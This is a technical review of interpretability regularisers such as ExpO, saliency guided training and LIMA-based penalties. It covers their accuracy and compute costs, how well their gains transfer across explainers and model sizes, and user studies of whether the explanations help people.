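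As the ExpO-Fidelity penalty grows stronger, the model approaches one that is linear everywhere. Fitting an ordinary linear regression first therefore gives a quick estimate of the worst-case loss of accuracy. If the regression predicts almost as well as the network, even a strong penalty will reduce accuracy little, though there is also little reason to keep the network. If the regression predicts much worse, as it would if the target were x², the penalty weight needs to be chosen carefully.

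With masking, the strength of the regulariser depends on how much of the input is hidden as well as on its weight. Sevillano and colleagues tested X-SHIELD on CIFAR-10 with 12% to 72% of the input hidden and found that accuracy was better when less was hidden. Yet saliency guided training, by Ismail and colleagues, hid half of the pixels in every image dataset and 60% to 80% of the words in the texts without losing more than half a point of accuracy. The image results probably differ because saliency guided training hides single pixels, whose neighbours show nearly the same thing, while X-SHIELD removes whole squares.

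Some research on inherently interpretable models lets the user adjust the penalty's weight to choose how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studies networks that predict from human-readable concepts but also have a side channel for other information, which the penalty discourages them from using. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the most accurate version of one such model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without. The loss of accuracy depends on the concepts, because a model doesn't need the side channel if its concepts cover everything relevant to the task.

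### Training time

The more predictable cost is computation. On CIFAR-10, Ismail and colleagues report these averages on the same graphics card:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 118 | 47 minutes |
| Saliency guided | 75 | 124 | 155 minutes |

Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once forwards and once backwards. Saliency guided training does this once to rank the pixels, then again for both the original and the masked images, which fits the threefold increase. It also doubles the memory needed for the data.

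Fine-tuning a network that had already undergone ordinary training took 70 epochs instead of 124. At 75 seconds per epoch, that is about 88 minutes instead of 155, a real saving for someone who already has the network. Someone starting from nothing also needs 47 minutes for the ordinary training, which brings the total to 135 minutes, not much less than 155. On MNIST, fine-tuning achieved about 70% of the full method's improvement in the removal test.

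Each model in the ExpO experiments trained within a few minutes on a desktop processor because the networks and most of the datasets are small. On MSD, which has 90 features, ExpO-1D took half as long per update as the full version, and Plumb and colleagues expect a bigger difference with more features.

Tuning multiplies the training time, since each weight or masking share tested requires a new run. Six runs of saliency guided training on CIFAR-10 would take over 15 hours. On ImageNet, a single epoch took Sevillano and colleagues about a day, so they shortened the epochs and gave up on comparing masking shares. A developer with a large model may thus have to guess the weight, without the protection that validation gave ExpO.

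Simpler models can also be harder to find in principle. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that joins three clauses with "or", where each clause joins yes-or-no features with "and". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn an accurate rule of this form. Learning becomes efficient if the rule can instead be one long "and" over combinations of three features. With 20 features there are up to 64,000 such combinations, so the rule a computer can find quickly may be too long to read.

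## Do the gains carry over to other explainers, data and model sizes?

A developer who trains a regularised model can't always control which explainer other people will run on it. If the gains appear only with the explainer that the penalty resembles, people who use other explainers will benefit little from the extra training.

### From LIME to MAPLE

MAPLE is a useful test for ExpO because it learns its neighbourhoods from the data, so they probably differ from those used in ExpO's penalty. LIME's neighbourhoods also differ, because Plumb and colleagues ran it with its default settings. The table compares the two explainers on the same networks. It omits the song dataset MSD, where MAPLE was too slow, and shows only the positive logit for SUPPORT2.

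| Dataset | MAPLE's NF, ordinary | MAPLE's NF, ExpO-Fidelity | Reduction in NF | Reduction in LIME's NF | Reduction in MAPLE's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autompgs | 0.018 | 0.0015 | 92% | 73% | 89% |
| communities | 0.31 | 0.24 | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| day | 0.0012 | 0.0000003 | over 99% | 97% | none |
| housing | 0.066 | 0.033 | 50% | 59% | 44% |
| music | 0.18 | 0.14 | 22% | 41% | 38% |
| winequality-red | 0.013 | 0.0028 | 78% | 92% | 79% |
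| SUPPORT2 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 49% | 72% | 62% |

MAPLE's fidelity improved on every dataset, though usually by less than LIME's. On "communities" and "music" the improvement was below the ExpO paper's stated minimum of 25%. The stability error on "day" didn't improve, but it was already below a millionth. ExpO-1D, the version that needs less computation, raised it to 0.0012, about 4,000 times the original value but still small in absolute terms.

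L1 and L2 penalties had almost no effect on MAPLE's scores. On the housing data, for example, the error went from 0.066 to 0.065 with L1 and 0.058 with L2. So the gains with MAPLE don't come from regularisation in general.

MAPLE does poorly on the "communities" data, which have 102 features. On the ordinary network, its point-fidelity error was 0.16, about half its neighbourhood-fidelity error, so much of the latter came from predicting how the output changes near a point. MAPLE fits its linear model to real data points, where related features vary together, but the test varies each feature independently. When features are strongly correlated, even a slight curve in the network can shift the fitted coefficients a lot, and ExpO reduces the curve without changing the correlations.

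The same results suggest trying a second explainer before retraining the network. On SUPPORT2, MAPLE described the ordinary network with an error of 0.035, lower than LIME's 0.051 on the regularised one. On the housing data, the corresponding errors were close, at 0.066 and 0.057. But MAPLE did much worse than LIME on "communities" and "music", and its explanations were less stable. On SUPPORT2, its stability error for the ordinary network was 0.34, compared with 0.026 for LIME.

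### Explainers of a different kind

MAPLE and LIME both use linear explanations, so a nearly linear model suits both. Plumb and colleagues also found that LIME has difficulty explaining small decision trees, which a person can read directly. How easy a model is to explain therefore depends on the form of the explanation.

SHAP and LIME can disagree even when a model is linear, because SHAP values depend on how far each feature is from its average as well as on its slope. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ from independent features, and at some input x₁ is 0.1 above its average and x₂ is 1 above. The coefficients, 3 and 2, rank x₁ first, but the SHAP values, 0.3 and 2, rank x₂ first. ExpO can't bring the two rankings closer, because the model is already exactly linear.

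A penalty can target such disagreements directly. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, run two explainers during training, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and minimise

(1 − λ) · L − λ · (μ · s + (1 − μ) · p).

L is the prediction loss, p is the correlation between the two lists of importance numbers, and s is the correlation between their rankings. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The plus sign before the second λ in the paper must be a mistake, because it would reward disagreement.

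They tested the method on three tables with six or seven features, using networks with three layers of 100 units. One of their measures is the share of feature pairs that two explainers put in the same order. On California house prices, this rose from 87% to 96% for the two explainers used in the penalty. For SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the penalty, it rose from 56% to 79%. This is good evidence that a gain can carry over to other explainers, at least on small tables.

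More agreement could also mean that all the explainers had become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added noise features to the data. On a dataset about electricity prices, LIME ranked at least one noise feature among the top five in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty. A random ranking would do so over 98% of the time. This check wouldn't reveal whether the explainers agreed on a wrong ranking of the real features.

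The penalty also made the networks more linear, measured on flat slices through three random data points. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights, increased linearity about as much but hardly improved agreement. This fits the earlier example of a nearly straight line whose tiny ripple makes its gradients erratic.

### Time series and the type of network

Ismail and colleagues tested saliency guided training on ten artificial time-series datasets, with four types of network and six saliency methods. Each example is a grid of 50 features over 50 time steps. In part of the grid, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew which values were informative.

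They ranked the values by saliency and measured precision (how many of the top-ranked values are informative) and recall (how many of the informative values rank near the top). They averaged both over different cut-offs and subtracted the score of a random ranking. The table shows averages over the six saliency methods.

| Network | Precision, ordinary | Precision, saliency guided | Methods with better precision | Recall, ordinary | Recall, saliency guided |
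|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (TCN) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 6 of 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LSTM with input attention | 0.15 | 0.21 | 6 of 6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | −0.10 | −0.09 | 3 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Transformer | 0.00 | −0.02 | 1 of 6 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Precision improved with every saliency method for the convolutional network and for the LSTM with input attention, a recurrent network that reads the time steps in order. For the transformer, which uses attention to relate the time steps to one another, precision got worse with five of the six methods. With Gradient SHAP, for instance, it fell from 0.069 above random to 0.023 above random. According to the paper's appendix, the training improved recall for transformers, but in its averages recall fell with four of the six methods.

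A likely reason is that saliency guided training uses the network's gradients to decide what to hide. With ordinary training, the plain-gradient ranking was more precise than a random one for the convolutional network (by 0.106) and the LSTM with input attention (by 0.060), but less precise than random for the transformer and the plain LSTM. If the ranking is no better than chance, the method hides many informative values and trains the network to ignore them. Four types of network are too few to confirm this, but developers can check it with little effort on artificial data before choosing the method.

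Saliency guided training did remove one bias from the plain LSTM's saliency maps. In a separate test with the informative values placed early, in the middle or late, the maps of an LSTM trained without it mostly missed the early ones.

Precision is more trustworthy than recall here. The networks were almost perfectly accurate, but they could achieve this using only some of the informative values. An accurate saliency map would then leave out the rest and get low recall. For the two LSTMs, the share of values hidden in training varied from 2% to 80% between datasets, and a good share is harder to find on real data, where nobody knows which values are informative.

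### An audit of ordinary regularisation

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, August 2026) also compares explanations of models with and without regularisation, but it uses standard measures against overfitting rather than an interpretability regulariser. The regularised random forest and XGBoost model have shallower trees, among other changes. The regularised neural network was trained with weight decay, early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

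The models predict the level of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 features. The dataset has only 253 records, and the audit covers 30 of them. To score an explanation, the researchers replace its top k features with their averages and calculate

1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / |f(x)|.

They interpret a score near 1 as a sign that the top features matter, but it means the opposite, because the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't change at all. The next table shows their neural-network scores converted to the average relative change in the prediction, so higher values mean the replaced features mattered more.

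| Features replaced | Ordinary | Regularised |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top 3 | 16% | 5% |
| LIME's top 3 | 2% | 2% |
| Nearly all (82 of 83) | 27% | 20% |

SHAP's score rose from 0.839 to 0.947. Higher is worse on this measure, so SHAP's top three features had less effect on the regularised network. LIME's score barely changed, from 0.984 to 0.977. Ralinirina and colleagues don't explain the difference directly. Dropout may have spread the network's reliance over more features, so that no three of them mattered as much. LIME's top three had hardly any effect to begin with, so their effect could not fall much further.

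The regularised network also responded less when nearly all features were replaced, but that drop is too small to account for SHAP's result. It was a worse classifier too, with its AUROC down from 0.999 to 0.888. The audit shows that regularisation can affect two explainers differently, but it isn't evidence for or against ExpO or masking penalties.

### From small tables to ImageNet

The largest network that Plumb and colleagues considered has five layers of 500 units, or about a million weights, and their widest dataset has 102 features. The computation ExpO-Fidelity needs grows at least with the cube of the number of features, so the least-squares fit for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, would take more than 10¹⁵ operations.

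Dividing the photograph into 64 squares, as LIME users often do, would make the linear model easy to fit. But the network would still have to process at least 65 altered copies of every training image, because that model has 65 coefficients, including the intercept. Plumb and colleagues didn't try dividing images this way.

Masking penalties need only one altered copy of each input, which is why Sevillano and colleagues could train X-SHIELD on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. This shows that the method is feasible at this size, but they didn't compare the trained model's explanations with those of an ordinarily trained model.

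Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, provide that comparison for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They fine-tuned two sizes, ViT-B and ViT-L, with roughly 90 and 300 million parameters. Their penalty needs no annotation and uses an explainer called LIMA:

1. Divide the image into 16 regions. LIMA adds regions one at a time, choosing those that best support the prediction and leave little evidence for it elsewhere. It stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7.
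2. Flip the image or transform it in another way that keeps its label.
3. Penalise the network if the same regions, in their new positions, don't rank first at each step or don't reach 0.7 together.

The table compares the networks with and without this penalty. Grad-ECLIP is a gradient-based explainer that the penalty doesn't use.

| Explainer and score | ViT-B, ordinary | ViT-B, regularised | ViT-L, ordinary | ViT-L, regularised |
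|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, insertion (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| LIMA, deletion (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| LIMA, importance inside the object's box | 55% | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Grad-ECLIP, importance inside the object's box | 74% | 75% | 45% | 51% |

The large gains in insertion and deletion are not very surprising, because the penalty trains the network on nearly the same quantities. With Grad-ECLIP, localisation hardly changed on the smaller network and improved by six percentage points on the larger one. Jiao and colleagues call the transfer "partial", which seems fair.

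They also trained the networks with two older penalties, GC and CGC, this time applied to Grad-ECLIP's maps. Both lowered LIMA's insertion score, from 0.45 to 0.43 and 0.41 on ViT-B. Training for one explainer can therefore worsen another's results. However, these runs also used a learning rate four times as high, which may have contributed.

The exact figures need some caution because different parts of the paper report that LIMA's regions cover 24%, 31% and 37% of the image for what appears to be the same regularised ViT-B.

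The penalty also slows training. Applying it at only every twentieth step increased the time for an ImageNet epoch on one graphics card from 2.6 to 5.4 hours. If those steps account for all of the extra 2.8 hours, applying the penalty at every step would add about 56 hours per epoch.

### Language models

Few studies compare the same language model with and without a regulariser that needs no annotation. The closest is the work on REGEX, which improved most explanation scores for BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. This shows that transformers can benefit, despite the poor time-series results, but REGEX relies heavily on smoothness penalties as well as masking.

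Recent work on larger models mostly doesn't test whether interpretability regularisers make post-hoc explanations more faithful. Steerling-8B, from Madsen and colleagues, relies on a special architecture and labelled concepts for its explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on explanations built to score well on faithfulness. The models then explain their own answers, so the study doesn't show whether LIME or a saliency map would describe the models better after this training.

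ExpO and saliency guided training explain a single number or a set of class probabilities, while a chatbot's answer may consist of hundreds of words, each with its own probabilities. To extend these regularisers to chatbots, a developer would first have to decide which of these outputs the explanation should describe, and then do the additional runs with a much larger model.

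## Do people use the explanations better?

Better scores matter only if people can use the explanations. Plumb and colleagues tested this for ExpO in a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

### The house-price task

The study imitates a situation often used to argue for local explanations, in which someone who dislikes a model's prediction uses the explanation to decide what to change. In each round, participants saw a house from the housing dataset and had to raise its predicted price by a fixed amount, into a target range.

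The screen showed the ordinary and the regularised model side by side, both starting from the same house. Each feature had a button and a number showing the explanation's estimate of how much one click would raise the price. A click changed that feature by a fixed amount, and the participant then saw the new price and a new explanation. Plumb and colleagues hid the feature names so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. They also hid the signs of the effects, so a click on "+" was always supposed to raise the price, but with the ordinary model it sometimes lowered the price.

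Every participant completed five rounds with both models, and the researchers randomised which model appeared as Condition A. The number of steps stayed similar from round to round, so people don't seem to have learned general patterns.

| | Ordinary | ExpO | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per round | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Explanations more useful | 11 people | 28 people | 15 people |
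| Price changed more as expected | 11 people | 26 people | 17 people |

ExpO reduced the number of steps by 30% (p = 0.001). The p-values for the two preference questions, 0.012 and 0.042, test whether all three answers were equally common, which isn't quite the right comparison. Comparing 28 with 11 and 26 with 11 directly gives p-values of about 0.01 and 0.02, so both preferences remain significant, but only about half of the participants preferred the regularised model on each question.

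These figures cover 54 of the 60 participants. Most rounds took between 5 and 20 steps, but a few took hundreds, probably because of random clicking, so Plumb and colleagues removed everyone who had a round in the top 1% for number of steps. This rule is reasonable, but it depends on the quantity the study measures, and they hadn't preregistered it. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper wrote that preregistration would have been a plus. Results for all 60 people, using medians to limit the effect of extreme rounds, would show whether the exclusions mattered.

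### What the algorithmic agent adds

People may get bored, click at random or carry over what they learn from one model to the other. Plumb and colleagues therefore also gave the task to a simple program that sees only the explanations. If the price still has to change by |y − t| and the explanation gives feature i the coefficient cᵢ, the program scores the feature as

sᵢ = −λ · | |cᵢ| − |y − t| |

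and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ). It therefore favours the feature whose estimated effect is closest to the change still needed. Suppose the price has to rise by 1 and three features have estimated effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 5, the program picks them with probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. With λ = 0 it picks all three equally often, and with a very large λ it nearly always picks the first. Some randomness is necessary because a program that always takes the best-looking feature can get stuck in a loop.

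The program also needed fewer steps with the regularised model, though Plumb and colleagues show its results only as a plot. The program's improvement makes it unlikely that the human result came from boredom or learning. Because the program only matches numbers, we can't infer from its performance whether people understand the explanations.

Researchers now also use language models as substitutes for human participants, because human studies are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass the explanations. The ExpO program can't bypass them, because it has only the coefficients and the remaining gap.

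### Why the task became easier

The most obvious reason for the improvement is that the explanations were more accurate. One participant wrote that the regularised model "seemed to do what I expected more often", and another wrote that the ordinary model's predictions seemed unrelated to how the price changed. The task rewards the predictable behaviour that ExpO trains for. The study is therefore good evidence that people can notice and use a gain in fidelity, but it doesn't test other uses of explanations, such as detecting that a model relies on the wrong feature.

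People may also have needed fewer clicks with the regularised model because each click moved the price further. In the five housing examples that Plumb and colleagues print, the largest coefficient averages 0.33 for the ordinary model and 0.46 for the regularised one. Even if both explanations were perfectly accurate, someone who always clicked the strongest feature would therefore need about 29% fewer clicks with the regularised model, which is almost the whole reported difference.

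This calculation is rough because the houses in the study may have been different and LIME's coefficients for the ordinary model aren't very reliable. But the same difference in slopes affects the program, so its results can't rule this reason out. A better measure would be the gap between the change the explanation predicted and the actual change. Participants' answers about their expectations come closest to this, and they favour ExpO.

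Some participants preferred the ordinary model, mostly because they reached the target quickly. Plumb and colleagues suspect that these participants benefited from the model's erratic behaviour, since its prediction can jump unexpectedly into the target range even when the explanation is inaccurate. Speed is therefore an imperfect measure of explanation quality, and here it is biased against ExpO.

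The study also makes the task easier than it would be in real life. Participants got a new explanation after every click, so they only had to predict the effect of the next click. A rejected loan applicant may have to plan several months of changes from a single explanation, which has to be accurate much further from the starting point. Plumb and colleagues also treat all changes as equally practical, but the regularised housing model relies most on the share of lower-status residents in the area, which a homeowner cannot change.

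The study covers one dataset and compares ExpO only with ordinary training. One reviewer found the result unsurprising and asked for a comparison with other methods. The most informative comparison would be with an ordinary linear regression. Its coefficients are exact everywhere, so every click would change the prediction as the explanation indicated, and participants might do at least as well as with ExpO. If they did, accuracy would be the main reason to prefer the regularised network on this dataset.

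### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

Tests with people are still uncommon. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a survey in which only about 20% of work on automatic measures of explanation quality included real users. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025), which combines regularisation terms with architectural changes, leaves human evaluation to future work.

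In the most careful recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the accuracy of the explanations directly rather than using a regulariser. They created curves of 200 points that rise and fall at random, and added a peak or a valley 30 points wide to each. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random curves had peaks and valleys of their own, so participants needed a heat map to know where to look.

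A fully correct heat map covered all of the added peak or valley. In the other three conditions, the researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. They randomly assigned 200 people to the four conditions. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half right.

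| Correctness of the heat map | Average share predicted correctly | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did much worse at 70% correctness than at 100%, so correctness clearly matters. The comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive. People did 6.6 percentage points worse at 85%, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

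Baer and colleagues interpret the lack of a further drop below 70% as a sign of a threshold. However, people in the 70% condition were only 4.4 points above chance. A further drop of 10 points, the size the preregistered test was designed to rule out, would have put them well below chance. An easier task might have shown a steady decline.

Even perfect heat maps didn't help everyone. In the 100% condition, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used.

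These percentages can't be translated into neighbourhood-fidelity error, because they measure whether the highlight is in the right place. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that every improvement in a score is useful. A regulariser could improve explanations that are already good enough, or improve bad ones too little for them to help. Baer and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so we can't tell whether the worst heat maps misled people or just didn't help.

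### When faithfulness scores don't predict usefulness

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study with real image classifiers. The researchers analysed data from the 723 of 1,150 participants who passed their checks. Participants saw images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heat maps from one of six explainers. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without heat maps, so the maps could help only by teaching them something general about the classifier.

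The benefit varied greatly between tasks:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background. People predicted 62% of its answers correctly without explanations and 82% after training with Grad-CAM, the best explainer for this task.
- Another classified leaves from two plant families. Accuracy rose from 75% to 85% with SmoothGrad.
- The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six explainers improved significantly on the 60% that people achieved without explanations.

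Colin and colleagues compared these results with the explainers' deletion scores and found that explainers with better scores were no more useful and, if anything, slightly less so. They suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because the two species look alike in the highlighted regions. This fits Rudin's objection that such maps don't show how a network uses the regions it relies on.

This is a reason for caution about deletion scores, but not direct evidence against regularisers. The six explainers also differ in how detailed and readable their maps are, which could hide a benefit of faithfulness. A regulariser changes the model while the explainer stays the same, so a fair test would show people the same kind of heat map from an ordinary and a regularised network.

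### Stability may matter for a different task

Nofshin and colleagues argue that the property an explanation needs depends on what people use it for. They optimised explanations for different properties, tested them on simulated users, then checked the simulations' predictions with real people on three tasks. Faithfulness was important for predicting a model's output and for detecting that it had used a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. Robustness, which is close to what the stability error S measures, was the important property for predicting how the output would change if the input changed.

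The house-price task is mostly of this last kind. ExpO improved both fidelity and stability on the housing data, so its user study can't show which of the two helped. This matters in practice because ExpO's results may not apply to an auditor looking for forbidden features.

*Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, a small study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, also found a benefit from stability but none from fidelity. Thirty people predicted students' grades using LIME and SHAP explanations, which the researchers had edited by hand to vary their accuracy. Participants made more appropriate decisions with explanations than without, but did equally well with accurate and inaccurate ones. They did better when LIME's explanations stayed similar after small changes to the student's data.

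The null result for fidelity is weak evidence of no effect. Each person did only two tasks per condition, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. The instructions also told participants to use the true importance of the features, so they may not have needed an accurate explanation. Wang and colleagues call their measure "behaviour-based trust", but it counts appropriate decisions, which is closer to performance.

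### Preferences are not performance

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* describes one of the few other studies in which people compared explanations of differently trained models. In it, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw saliency maps from three networks, without being told which network each map came from. They rated two statements from 1 to 5, that the map was sufficient to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification.

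| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Chose its map as the clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the smoothed network's maps. But nobody asked them to predict the network's answers or find its mistakes, and other evidence suggests that ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people who saw the least accurate heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they barely did better than guessing.

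The students' trust went up even though the network had become worse at classifying ordinary images. Accuracy fell on both datasets in the study, from about 90% to 80% on pictures of clothing and from 91% to 81% on CIFAR-10. The smoothed network resisted adversarial changes much better, so it was more trustworthy in that respect, but the students were rating its classifications of ordinary test images.
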